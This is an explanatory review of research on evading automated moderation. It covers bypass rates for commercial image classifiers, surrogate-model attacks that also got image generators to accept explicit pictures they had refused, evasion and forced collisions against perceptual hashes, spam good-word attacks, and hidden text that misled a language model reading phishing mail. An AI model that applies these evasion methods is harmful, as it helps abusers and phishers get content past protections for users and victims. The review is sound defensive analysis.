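For blur and noise, Alecci and colleagues used the strongest version of each altered picture that still met a minimum similarity to the original. They measured similarity with a standard formula that compares image structure at several scales. With a low minimum, one kind of noise got 45.53% of the flagged pictures past Amazon's service, 31.68% past Google's and 30.37% past OpenAI's. With nearly a thousand pictures per service, Amazon's higher rate can't be due to chance, but the small gap between Google and OpenAI easily could be.

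An attacker could follow the same procedure without feedback from the service, because anyone can calculate the similarity on their own computer. The attacker would then submit each picture only once.

On OpenAI's service only, Alecci and colleagues also removed the similarity limit and gradually increased the strength of the noise or blur. Noise eventually changed the verdict on more than 99% of the flagged pictures, and blur on 86% to 89%, often well before maximum strength. These totals have the same weakness as the near-perfect success rates of 2019, because they include pictures too distorted for anyone to want to look at.

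### Violence, self-harm and memes

For other kinds of material, Alecci and colleagues tested only OpenAI's service, which is free. They used sexual, violent and self-harm images that Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had collected and labelled in *UnsafeBench*, and a collection of hateful memes. The three colour changes had bypass rates of 16% to 35% on the UnsafeBench images and 14% to 21% on the memes, compared with 1% to 8% on the pornography.

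In UnsafeBench, self-harm was the weakest category on average across all the alterations, followed by sexual content. Violent images were mostly the hardest to get past the classifiers. This is a problem for platforms with many young users, which may have bought the service mainly to stop pornography and assume that it protects equally well against everything else.

Part of the gap between the collections may come from the images themselves. The pornography is blatant and fairly uniform, and the service flagged 91% of it, compared with 23% of the UnsafeBench images and 12% of the memes. Those two collections also contain harmless images, but many of the images flagged in them may have been borderline, and borderline images are easier to push across the classifier's threshold. Qu and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded on images the classifier had been less confident about. Alecci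 and colleagues did not compare images that the service had scored with equal confidence, so their results don't show whether the service is more vulnerable in some categories or whether those categories contain more borderline images.

The meme result is harder to interpret because, according to the OpenAI documentation that Alecci and colleagues cite, omni-moderation checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm but checks only text for hate. They left UnsafeBench's hate category out of their test for this reason, but kept the hateful memes. The 1,337 memes that the service flagged presumably also looked violent or sexual, so the bypass rates for memes shouldn't be read as a measure of how well the service detects disguised hate.

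### How much the rates depend on the set-up

The similarity formula only imperfectly approximates a human viewer's judgement. Alecci and colleagues did not ask people whether the altered pictures were still recognisable or would still serve the poster's purpose, and they set no similarity limit for the colour changes. Colour change B was extremely effective against Amazon, but spammers in 2018 rarely manipulated colours, possibly because strange colours spoil an advertisement. Someone who posts pornography to harass a particular person may not care about that. The noise results seem more relevant to spam, since noise was the spammers' favourite method.

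The definition of "unsafe" also differed between providers. An altered picture counted as getting past Amazon's service only if every label disappeared, so a platform that blocks only the "Explicit Nudity" label would probably let more altered pictures through. With Google's service, a platform that also blocks pictures rated "possible" would catch more altered pictures, but it would block more innocent ones too. These settings could change the order of the three providers, so the table is a poor reason to switch providers, though it does justify checking one's own settings against altered pictures.

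Finally, as in the 2023 test on a commercial detector, no flag led to the researchers losing an account. A live platform might also run a second classifier on an altered picture, limit new accounts or have a moderator review the picture. But a platform that relies on one of these services alone gets only the protection that the researchers measured.

### Alterations prepared out of sight

All the alterations so far were blind. A more skilled attacker can fit the change to a surrogate model, and success then depends on how often the result transfers to the real target. In one recent test it always did. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, took ten explicit pictures that two small commercial detectors, NSFW Check and Nyckel, had both flagged with average confidence above 98%. They altered each picture slightly so that public versions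 of the image-and-text model CLIP would represent it much as they represent a photograph of a toy. Repeating this with ten different toy photographs produced 100 altered pictures. Neither detector flagged any of them, and both rated them as neutral with about 91% confidence.

The method itself is about ten years old. The researchers chose it deliberately, to show what an attacker could do without inventing anything.

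Ten pictures is a very small sample, though, and Zhang and colleagues picked them by hand. Each picture appears ten times among the 100 versions, so the versions are not independent trials. If the attack worked on only 74% of pictures, it would still succeed on all ten about once in twenty tries. However, the originals were not borderline cases, so weak initial verdicts don't explain the result.

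It is also unclear how far the result extends to other detectors. Many explicit-image classifiers, including four of the five conventional classifiers in UnsafeBench, use CLIP to turn a picture into numbers and add only a small trained component on top. If NSFW Check and Nyckel work the same way, which is unknown, the surrogate was nearly a copy of the target and the perfect score is less surprising. The test did not include Amazon's or Google's moderation services, or omni-moderation.

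Some evidence suggests that the altered pictures also fool bigger models. Image generators from xAI, OpenAI and Google refused to turn any of the ten originals into a cartoon, but accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the kind of toy. A generator's refusal differs from an upload filter's decision, but both depend on the model recognising what the picture shows.

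The method's changes to an image are small but visible, especially in high-resolution pictures. They also work less well on images with prominent text, probably because large models are good at recognizing text. The spammers on Tieba and Weibo needed text or a QR code in every picture, so this attack could be less useful to them than to someone who only wants to post pornography.

An attacker doesn't need a surrogate if the operator runs a publicly available classifier, because anyone can download the same model and experiment on it in private with full access to the weights. Keeping the operator's copy on a server therefore hides very little. Qu and colleagues took images that a classifier had labeled correctly and altered them with three standard attacks that use the weights, keeping the changes too small to notice. Under the most effective attack, the five conventional classifiers still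 labeled at most 0.3% of those images correctly.

LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two large open models that can describe images in words, did better, but the most effective attack on each still left them with only 16% to 47% of their correct verdicts. Qu and colleagues report higher averages for these two models, 56% to 73%, but those averages include random noise, which barely affected any of the models. An attacker would use the most effective method. These figures are not bypass rates, because they also count harmless pictures that the attack turned into false alarms.

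At the tiny strength that Qu and colleagues used, random noise left at least 94% of each classifier's verdicts unchanged. The noise that got 30% to 46% of pornographic pictures past the commercial services in Alecci and colleagues' tests was much more visible. An attacker has to calculate a change only if it needs to be invisible. Yuan and colleagues found that spammers accepted visible changes instead of calculating invisible ones.

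### Errors before anyone alters a picture

An attacker has little reason to alter explicit pictures if the classifier already misses many unaltered ones. UnsafeBench tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, some from the web and some from a gallery of AI-generated pictures, labelled as safe or unsafe in eleven categories. Five of the classifiers were conventional, and three were general models that can answer questions about a picture: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

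They scored each classifier with a number called F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are really unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. One that catches 80% of the unsafe pictures, with 80% of its flags correct, scores 0.8. The results for sexual content were:

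| Classifier | Images from the web | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Filter built into Stable Diffusion | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |

Of the eight classifiers, all but Q16 cover sexual content, and five of those seven did worse on AI-generated pictures. Training probably explains much of the difference. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained on real pornography, while MultiHeaded was trained only on AI-generated images and does better on those. The classifiers trained on real pictures did particularly badly on nudity in a painted style and on grids of small pictures. To check this, Qu and colleagues made painted and grid versions of 17 real pictures that the classifiers had classified correctly, and accuracy generally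 fell as the change became stronger.

An operator whose users post a lot of AI-generated art therefore can't rely on an accuracy figure that the vendor measured on photographs. For most of the classifiers, the attacks also overturned a larger share of correct verdicts on AI-generated pictures than on images from the web, by up to ten percentage points.

Other categories had worse scores than sexual content. The best classifier for self-harm reached 0.590, and the best for hate reached 0.533. In the hate category, GPT-4V missed 14% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones, while Q16 missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. Either would be difficult to use without human reviewers. The poor scores for self-harm are consistent with Alecci and colleagues' finding that it was the easiest category to disguise, although the two studies tested different models.

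The labels are open to dispute. In the published version, Qu and colleagues report that agreement between the people who labelled the images was 0.697, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their 2024 preprint gave 0.47 for the same number of images. Alecci and colleagues cite other researchers who found mislabelled images in the collection, so they used each service's own first verdict as their starting point.

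F1 also depends on how common unsafe pictures are. They make up about 40% of the labelled images in UnsafeBench but are far rarer on most platforms, which would lower precision and therefore F1. The table is useful for comparing classifiers, but not for predicting how any of them would perform on a live service. GPT-4V is also an old model, and Qu and colleagues did not test the three commercial moderation services that Alecci and colleagues attacked.

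### From a service to a platform

OpenAI built omni-moderation on GPT-4o, a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks). Omni-moderation let through far fewer pictures than Amazon's service after colour change B, but more than Google's after each of the three colour changes and about as many as Google's after the noise. Amazon and Google don't disclose enough about their models for this comparison to show whether the newer design helps. In UnsafeBench, LLaVA and InstructBLIP resisted attacks better than the conventional classifiers, so a large model may well be an improvement. But size alone doesn't make a model robust, and an operator who switches to a large one still has to test it with altered pictures.

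A bypass rate of 45% applies only to altered pictures, not to all the pornography on a platform, and most uploaders may never alter theirs. Amazon's service missed 38 of the 1,000 pornographic pictures before any alteration. If users altered 1% of their explicit uploads with the noise that worked best, about four more pictures per 1,000 would get through. Alteration would cause more misses than ordinary errors do only if users altered more than about 9% of their explicit uploads. That threshold is about 5% for Google, which missed fewer unaltered pictures, and 32% for OpenAI, which missed more.

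None of these studies measured what share of explicit uploads people alter. Yuan and colleagues came closest, but they counted only altered advertisements that were still online, not unaltered explicit pictures or failed attempts. The share probably also changes with the filter, because spammers have more reason to alter pictures once unaltered ones are blocked.

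## Evidence on matching images against lists of known abuse

Hash matching compares each picture's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from known abuse images. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't have to classify pictures unlike anything in its training data, and with a strict setting it raises few false alarms. Hosts still need classifiers to detect new abuse images. *Squint Hard Enough*, by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, points out that services can share a list of fingerprints without storing or exchanging the illegal pictures. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, by Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), reports that PhotoDNA alone has over 70 corporate users.

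### How the threshold works

The filter measures how far an uploaded picture's fingerprint is from each one on the list. The picture matches if at least one distance is within a threshold *T*:

match if *d*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) ≤ *T* for at least one listed picture *y*

Here *h*(*x*) is the fingerprint of the uploaded picture and *d* is the distance between two fingerprints. If the fingerprints are bit strings, the distance is usually the number of positions in which they differ.

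Unlike an exact file fingerprint such as MD5, a perceptual hash changes gradually with the picture, so a resized copy's hash stays close to the original's. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) suspect in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* that this useful property also makes evasion possible.

Suppose a list contains one invented 12-bit fingerprint, 1011 0010 1100, and users upload five pictures:

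| Uploaded picture | Fingerprint | Distance | *T* = 1 | *T* = 3 | *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, resized | 1011 0010 1101 | 1 | match | match | match |
| Copy with a caption | 1010 0110 1101 | 3 | no | match | match |
| Copy, heavily edited | 0010 0110 1001 | 5 | no | no | match |
| Innocent beach photo | 1001 1010 0110 | 4 | no | no | match |
| Innocent cat photo | 0110 0011 1010 | 6 | no | no | no |

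The strictest threshold catches one of the three copies, while the loosest catches all three but also the beach photo. Of the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings, 13 are within distance 1 of the listed one, 299 within distance 3 and 1,586 within distance 5. Real fingerprints are much longer (256 bits for Meta's PDQ and 1,152 for PhotoDNA), so those of different pictures can be farther apart, but the number of false matches still rises steeply as the threshold loosens.

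Jain and colleagues estimated how many pictures PDQ would wrongly match if it checked the 4.5 billion that people shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017 against a list of 100,000 entries. They estimated about a million wrong matches a day at the strictest of their three thresholds and 1.6 billion at the loosest. They assumed that one picture in 10,000, or 450,000 a day, was illegal. Even if the strictest threshold caught all of them, about two in three matches would be wrong.

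A longer list also produces more false matches, because each upload has more entries to match by accident. When Jain and colleagues lengthened the list to 500,000 entries, the false-positive rate at the strictest setting rose from about 0.02% to 0.11%. If the rate kept growing in proportion, the list of 47.2 million entries they cite at the US clearinghouse would wrongly match about one innocent picture in ten. No service could operate with that error rate, so operators with long lists must be using much stricter thresholds than those in the study. Stricter thresholds reduce false matches but let more altered copies through.

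### Known pictures that no longer match

Researchers have studied evasion with ordinary photographs instead of abuse images. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, altered 50 photographs of faces and looked them up on four reverse image search engines, which use perceptual hashing to find copies of a picture. After the alteration, the share of photographs for which a true copy appeared among the first ten results fell from 100% to 0% on TinEye, from 96% to 36% on Google, from 86% to 58% on Yandex and from 34% to 0% on Bing. Hao and colleagues report complete success against Bing, but Bing had already failed to find copies of two thirds of the unaltered photographs. Yandex still found many of the originals, but 90% of its results were irrelevant pictures.

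*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), an analysis of scanning on users' own devices, cites this work as evidence that attackers can evade a server-side system even with few queries. That seems right in principle, since the researchers did not tailor the images to each engine, although they did strengthen the alterations after a first trial. The exact rates probably don't carry over to an abuse filter, which has its own threshold and doesn't rank results for a reader.

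Jain and colleagues got even higher success rates. They made 10,000 attempts on each of five fingerprint functions, including PDQ but not PhotoDNA, and only one attempt failed. At the loosest threshold for PDQ, the researchers considered the changes imperceptible in only about 73% of the altered pictures. Adding altered copies to the list would not have helped much, because repeated attempts on one picture produced widely different fingerprints.

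In this test, the attacker could see the fingerprint of any picture, as someone might with a scanner on their own phone. A server would reveal only whether it had blocked the upload. But Meta has published PDQ, so anyone can compute its fingerprints in private, just as they can experiment on a publicly available classifier.

Madden and colleagues object that earlier studies allowed attackers unrealistic numbers of queries and too much visible change. They limited both in a test of 100 photographs and concluded that PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash were all notably robust. Their results support this for PDQ, where the best attack succeeded on 1% of the photographs. But the best attack succeeded on 28% for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA, which makes PhotoDNA hard to call robust. The limit on queries also has little relevance to PDQ, since an attacker with a private copy can make unlimited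 queries.

Madden and colleagues found that randomly changing some bits of each fingerprint reduced the best attack success rate against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. The same randomness would also make the fingerprints of ordinary copies differ more from the listed ones, so an operator would have to measure how many matches it loses.

Operators should no longer count on attackers not knowing how PhotoDNA works. Prokos and colleagues could study it because a copy had leaked, and *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026), published in March 2026, analyses its internal workings. CyberInsider reports that the researchers' reconstruction produced the same fingerprints as the original across large collections of pictures, and that they could evade matching, create false matches and partly recover pictures from fingerprints.

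### Innocent pictures that match

Someone can also alter a harmless picture until it matches an entry on the list. The filter then flags other people who share it, and reviewers have to sort out the false matches. In 2023, Prokos and colleagues tried this with 30 pairs of unrelated photographs and forced a match for 17 pairs with PhotoDNA and all 30 with PDQ. Refined versions of the attack raised the success rate against PhotoDNA to as much as 90%. Each attempt took a few hours of computing, and the closest PDQ matches were visibly noisy.

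Madden and colleagues, by contrast, failed to force any matches. They used a much stricter threshold for how close two fingerprints had to be than Prokos and colleagues did, so the results don't contradict each other. A stricter threshold makes it harder to force a match, but it also makes evasion easier.

False matches also happen without an attacker. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported several pairs of different faces with identical NeuralHash fingerprints among about 65,000 pictures. In theory, finding one such pair should have taken around 281 trillion pictures. With PhotoDNA, they found close but not identical fingerprints after about 25,000 to 131,000 pictures, depending on the threshold.

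A collection of 65,000 faces contains more than two billion pairs, so a collision between any two particular pictures is very unlikely. But a service compares each upload with its whole list. If one pair in two billion collides, a list of a million faces would match about one innocent face in 2,000. Real lists don't consist of portraits, so the actual rate could be quite different.

A host that receives 10 million pictures a day and wrongly matches only 0.02% of them still has to review 2,000 innocent pictures daily. Prokos and colleagues note that providers often ban people they have reported for child abuse material, even when the police later find that the match was false.

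### How much secrecy and human review help

Prokos and colleagues were mainly worried about plans to scan encrypted messages. They acknowledge that ordinary server-side matching is better protected, because legal agreements keep the lists confidential and people check alleged matches before the provider acts. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also recommends that people verify matches, and it recommends access controls and logging for the fingerprint database.

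Both measures mainly protect against false matches. An attacker needs a listed fingerprint as a target to force one, and a reviewer who looks at the picture can see that it is harmless. Neither measure does much against evasion, because someone redistributing a known picture already has it and doesn't need the list, and no reviewer sees an altered copy that doesn't match.

Keeping the list secret also protects the people in the pictures. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), attackers can recover information about an image from its PDQ, NeuralHash or PhotoDNA fingerprint. Madden and colleagues found less leakage and could not reconstruct recognisable faces. Because these findings conflict, an operator should treat the fingerprints as sensitive data.

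Defenders of matching can plausibly argue that most people who redistribute known pictures alter them only lightly or not at all, but none of these robustness studies measured this. Hao and colleagues looked at 2,010 pictures that people had manipulated for other reasons, such as spreading misinformation. More than half were still close enough to the originals to match, and the rest had typically been changed drastically.

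Prokos and colleagues report less reassuring results. They set thresholds strict enough that no two different pictures in a collection of 157 matched, then tested edited versions of the same pictures. PhotoDNA and PDQ both recognised every unaltered copy, but recall on the sets of edited copies ranged from 34% to 71% for PhotoDNA and from 34% to 100% for PDQ. An operator might well choose a looser threshold, but it can safely count lightly edited copies as covered only if it has tested them at its own setting.

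Opinions differ on how well matching works in practice. *CaseLinker* (2026), which describes software for analysing child-abuse cases, calls matching systems highly effective at identifying known material at scale. But more than 800 scientists and researchers argue in an open letter, covered in Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026), that current technology can't reliably detect even known material across hundreds of millions of users.

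To judge how well a filter works on a live service, one would need to know what share of the known abuse images uploaded there it matches. An operator can count the matches, but has no record of the known images that got through unless a user or a later check finds them. A high match count could mean that the filter works well or that the service attracts a lot of abuse material.

Replacing a weak fingerprint function is harder than updating a classifier, because a service that holds only the old fingerprints can't calculate new ones without the original pictures. *Media Integrity and Authentication* lists this difficulty among the limits of hash databases. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem for neural-network fingerprints by adding protection on top of the existing system, without retraining it.

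### What the rules say in autumn 2026

In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom issues codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. A provider that follows all the relevant measures counts as complying with the corresponding duties, but it may use other measures if it can show they are equally effective. The first codes, from March 2025, recommended that some services use hash matching to detect known child sexual abuse material.

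In May 2026, Ofcom decided to extend this approach to intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Its *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain providers match uploads against a database at least as good as StopNCII.org, which it describes as the leading third-party database. The measure is for services where users can post photographs, videos or other images. Its *Explanatory memorandum* specifies perceptual hash matching, so exact file matching would not be enough. Ofcom expected the change to take effect in autumn 2026, subject to the parliamentary process. An image host with British users should check whether the measure is now in force and applies to it.

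Ofcom has a separate power to issue Technology Notices about terrorism and child abuse content. It planned to publish its guidance on using this power and its advice on minimum accuracy standards in spring 2026.

EU law permits voluntary detection but doesn't yet require it. Privacy rules for electronic communications restrict the scanning of users' messages, and a temporary exemption for detecting child abuse material expired on 3 April 2026. CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* reports that several technology companies had said they would keep scanning when necessary. *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection* (Bicer, 2026) reports that the Council gave final approval on 23 July to a new exemption, meant to last until 3 April 2028.

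The new exemption doesn't cover messaging services that use end-to-end encryption, which prevents the provider from reading messages. It also excludes services that have used such encryption before or will introduce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. In March, the European Parliament had voted to limit detection to known material and material flagged by users or trusted organisations. A provider that wants to scan messages with a classifier for new material would therefore need to check the final text before relying on the exemption.

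The European Commission proposed in 2022 to make detection compulsory, and the Parliament and the Council are still negotiating permanent rules.

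## Evidence on spam, phishing and text filters

Hash matching works because people share the same pictures repeatedly. Spammers can reword a message in seconds, so email filters often have to classify messages they have not encountered before. Attackers can also change text more freely than pictures. Blurring a picture spoils it a little for every viewer, but a spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and add other words around it, or hide the added words from readers.

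### Adding innocent words

Early statistical spam filters learned from past mail how strongly each word pointed towards spam. A popular type, the naive Bayes filter, adds up the evidence roughly like this:

score = log(*P*(spam) ÷ *P*(legitimate)) + the sum, over all words in the message, of log(*P*(word | spam) ÷ *P*(word | legitimate))

*P*(spam) is the share of incoming mail that is spam, and *P*(word | spam) is the share of spam that contains the word. The filter blocks a message if its score exceeds a threshold. The filter is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others, so it can't detect when words make no sense together.

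If half of all mail is spam, the first term is zero. If "refinance" appears in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, it adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the score. If "agenda" appears in 0.5% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, it subtracts the same amount. "Agenda" therefore cancels "refinance", and a spammer can bring the message below the threshold by adding enough words like "agenda".

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a paper they presented in 2005, measured how many words this takes. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other, a "maximum entropy" filter, was a logistic regression, the kind of classifier that Google later used for phishing pages. Lowd and Meek then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter:

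| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 898 or more | 845 or more |
| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search using test messages | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Longer search using test messages | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because a lot of spam already contained random words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) stresses that random or common words did not work against a naive Bayes filter.

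The figures of 112 and 149 words overstate how well an attacker would do without feedback. They come from different word lists, and an attacker who couldn't test the lists wouldn't have known which to use. The list drawn from Reuters news articles took only 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against the other filter.

At the same false-positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but an attacker who could send test messages needed to add only about a third as many words to get past it. The filter gave some words very large weights. The word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail supplied 63% of the change a typical spam message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words.

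The number of test messages an attacker can justify sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts. A large provider is therefore a more attractive target than a small company with its own filter, unless many small companies use the same filter.

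Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the words from the longer search cut the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After Lowd and Meek added examples of the doctored spam to the training data, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. However, the test messages used words from the same lists as the training examples. The experiment shows that a filter can learn to ignore a word list after training on spam that uses it. A spammer can then look for a new list, so the result depends on whether filters are retrained faster than spammers find new words.

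Retraining on doctored messages could also hurt innocent senders, because the filter learns to associate words that appear in ordinary mail with spam. Virus Bulletin describes an attack on a filter's training data that made the filter more likely to classify messages as spam, which raised its false-positive rate. After each retraining, an operator should check how much legitimate mail the filter blocks, as well as how much spam it catches.

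These numbers come from filters trained on 2004 email, with a 10% false-positive rate that no provider would accept. Lowd and Meek attribute part of that rate to users' labelling mistakes. Current filters also check the sender, the links and the route a message took. The arithmetic still applies to any filter that lets good signs offset bad ones, because the attacker can choose how many good signs to add.

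### A copied scoring model

The spammer in that experiment learned only whether the filter blocked a message. A numerical score gives an attacker more information, and one commercial email filter let outsiders collect its scores.

MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, published in the public catalogue of security flaws on 30 March 2020, concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter that companies place in front of their mail servers. The filter wrote details of its spam scoring into the headers of messages it passed on. If a message was sent to a nonexistent address, the company's mail server could bounce it back to the sender with those headers still attached. An outsider could therefore learn how the filter had scored a message without having a mailbox at the company.

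Researchers collected such scores and used them to train a surrogate, or copycat, model. They could then study the copy to learn what made a message score well, without sending anything more to Proofpoint. According to MITRE, an attacker could use these insights to write emails that score better, with the aim of delivering malicious mail.

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint argued that the copying would achieve little, but did not deny that it worked. The researchers had copied an engine called MLX, which most customers used together with a newer engine. The newer engine updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so Proofpoint considered it immune to this kind of bulk copying. The copied number was also only an interim score within MLX, and the product did not use it directly to block spam. Proofpoint added that it updated its spam rules every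 five minutes, and that MLX detected only spam, not viruses or other malware.

These arguments are plausible, but Proofpoint published no measurements to support them, such as how many messages written with the help of the copy got past the whole product. An interim score can still help an attacker if it usually rises and falls with the final one. New rules every five minutes would not make the copy obsolete if the underlying model changed much more slowly. Proofpoint also said that the "vast majority" of customers used the newer engine, so some relied on MLX without it.

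Both MITRE and Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint also noted in its rating that working attack code existed and that the flaw was confirmed. It mainly recommended rejecting mail to nonexistent recipients before it reached the company's server, which stops the bounces. It listed removing the scores from the headers as optional, although it said that this would not make the product less effective. Rejecting such mail does not stop an attacker who can read a mailbox behind the filter, so an operator worried about copying would want to take both steps.

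The case is good evidence that outsiders can copy one component of a commercial filter from the scores it reveals, but it is not evidence that anyone evaded the complete filter. Neither MITRE nor Proofpoint mentions an attack on a customer or gives a bypass rate.

### Hidden text in real campaigns

Evidence of what attackers send comes mostly from security companies. *Too salty to handle*, a report by Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, describes a technique called hidden text salting, which the group monitored from March 2024 to July 2025. The attacker adds irrelevant text to an email and formats it so that the recipient can't see it, but a filter that reads the message's source code still processes it.

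In one scam that impersonated PayPal, the hidden text was a cheerful sentence about an order. This is close to the attack that Lowd and Meek studied, but hiding the text is a major improvement for the attacker, because a hundred extra words at the bottom of a message look odd if the recipient can see them. Other attackers inserted invisible characters inside a brand's name, so that a reader saw "Norton LifeLock" but a simple keyword search did not find it. Cisco Talos says that breaking up keywords makes campaigns significantly more successful, but gives no figures.

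Hidden text can also mislead the language detection that a filter relies on. A phishing email in English that impersonated the retailer Harbor Freight contained hidden French words, and Microsoft's language detection labelled the message as French. A filter that then applies rules written for French may miss English phrases that would normally identify the message as phishing. Cisco Talos does not say whether this message reached anyone's inbox.

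Language models can make the same mistake. Cisco Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the full source of a phishing email that told recipients to act to keep their password. After the researchers added a little hidden text, the model interpreted the email as an attempt to schedule a meeting. The researchers demonstrated this on a single message and do not claim that attackers had done it. Still, replacing an older classifier with a language model doesn't solve the problem if the model reads text that the recipient never sees.

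Cisco Talos recommends removing invisible text before classifying a message, so that the filter processes the same text the recipient sees. It also recommends treating hidden text as a warning sign. Among messages its customers reclassified over about a month in summer 2025, hidden content was much more common in spam than in legitimate mail. But legitimate senders also hide content, such as tracking images in marketing mail or alternative layouts for phones, so blocking every message with hidden content would stop many newsletters. Removing the hidden text before classification doesn't require the operator to decide whether to block such messages.

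The sample is also biased because it consists of messages that the filter misclassified and customers corrected. These may differ from ordinary mail, so the comparison cannot show what share of all spam contains hidden text. The trend is a little clearer, as Cisco Talos had already reported an increase in January 2025.

### A campaign disguised with AI

Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a phishing campaign that the company detected on 18 August 2025. The attackers had taken over a small business's email account and used it to send what looked like a notice about a shared file. The attachment was named to look like a PDF, but it was an image file in a format that can also contain code. When a recipient opened it, the code sent them to a web page that tested whether they were human, probably followed by a fake login page.

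The attackers had disguised the code as business data. The file began with an invisible chart of business performance, and a long series of words such as "revenue" and "shares" encoded the harmful instructions. Microsoft suspected that a language model had written the disguise, and its AI tool, Security Copilot, rated this highly likely because the code was unusually wordy, had generic comments and was more elaborate than its task required. Nobody confirmed this independently, and Microsoft says only that the attackers "likely" used AI.

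The disguise did not get the campaign through. According to Microsoft, its filter relied on signs that had little to do with how the code was written:

- The sender and the visible recipient were the same address, with the real targets hidden in blind copy.
- The attachment was an unusual file type with a name that suggested another type.
- The code led to a domain that Microsoft had already linked to phishing.
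- The file contained disguised code at all, whatever the disguise.
- The phishing site tracked its visitors and collected details about their browsers.

This supports Proofpoint's argument that a filter with several components is harder to evade than any one of them. An attacker can have a language model rewrite the code as often as they like, but they must register or steal each new domain, and reusing a domain from one campaign may expose the next.

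Microsoft sells the filter, though, and chose to write about a campaign that the filter had stopped. The campaign was small and mainly targeted organisations in the United States. Such a case can show which signals still work against an AI-written disguise, but not how often they work, because a company cannot describe campaigns it failed to notice.

*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, examines phishing messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. All of the messages had got past the companies' security layers. To investigate them, the researchers had to build a system that could overcome cloaking, which shows a security scanner something different from what the victim sees.

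These messages show that complete, layered filters miss some phishing. They can't be used to calculate the miss rate, because nobody knows how many phishing messages the employees failed to recognise or didn't report. They are probably less convincing than the rest of the phishing that got through, since at least one recipient recognised each of them.

### Phishing pages in the browser and on the server

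A phishing email usually leads to a web page, which a second filter may check. Google's browser-side filter was an early target because every copy of Chrome included the classifier. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, aimed to overcome two limits of earlier attacks on phishing classifiers: the attacker's changes could break the fake page or spoil its appearance, and the attacker needed almost complete knowledge of the classifier.

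Lei and colleagues tested attacks with three levels of knowledge about the classifier. The attacker knew the classifier's rules and their weights in the first, only the rules in the second, and only the score the classifier gave a page in the third. All three attacks succeeded on every page, took less than a second per page on average and preserved how the page looked and worked.

Google's daily retraining updated the weights in browsers, but that doesn't affect an attacker who uses the rules without the weights. Retraining helps much less if the classifier still uses the same features.

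Even the attack that required the least knowledge depended on seeing the classifier's score and making as many queries as necessary. Both are easy when the classifier runs on the attacker's own computer. The researchers justify assuming unlimited queries by saying that a limit would restrict the classifier's use. That is true of a filter that has to check every page a person visits, but much less true of a server that finds pages itself and has no obligation to give anyone a result.

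Lei and colleagues tested altered pages against Bitdefender's TrafficLight, a browser extension whose classifier they could not inspect. In the best result, 81.25% of the pages got through. The researchers also tried other products, but could not collect those products' verdicts automatically.

They also proposed a defence, Pelican, which compares the structure of each new page with that of phishing pages the filter has recently caught. It detected all 915 altered pages in their test. This makes sense because a phisher who starts from a page the filter already knows will usually leave most of its structure in place. But the attack had been designed to fool Google's classifier, not Pelican. An attacker who knew about the comparison could change the structure too, or start with a new page.

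### Thirty queries against research detectors

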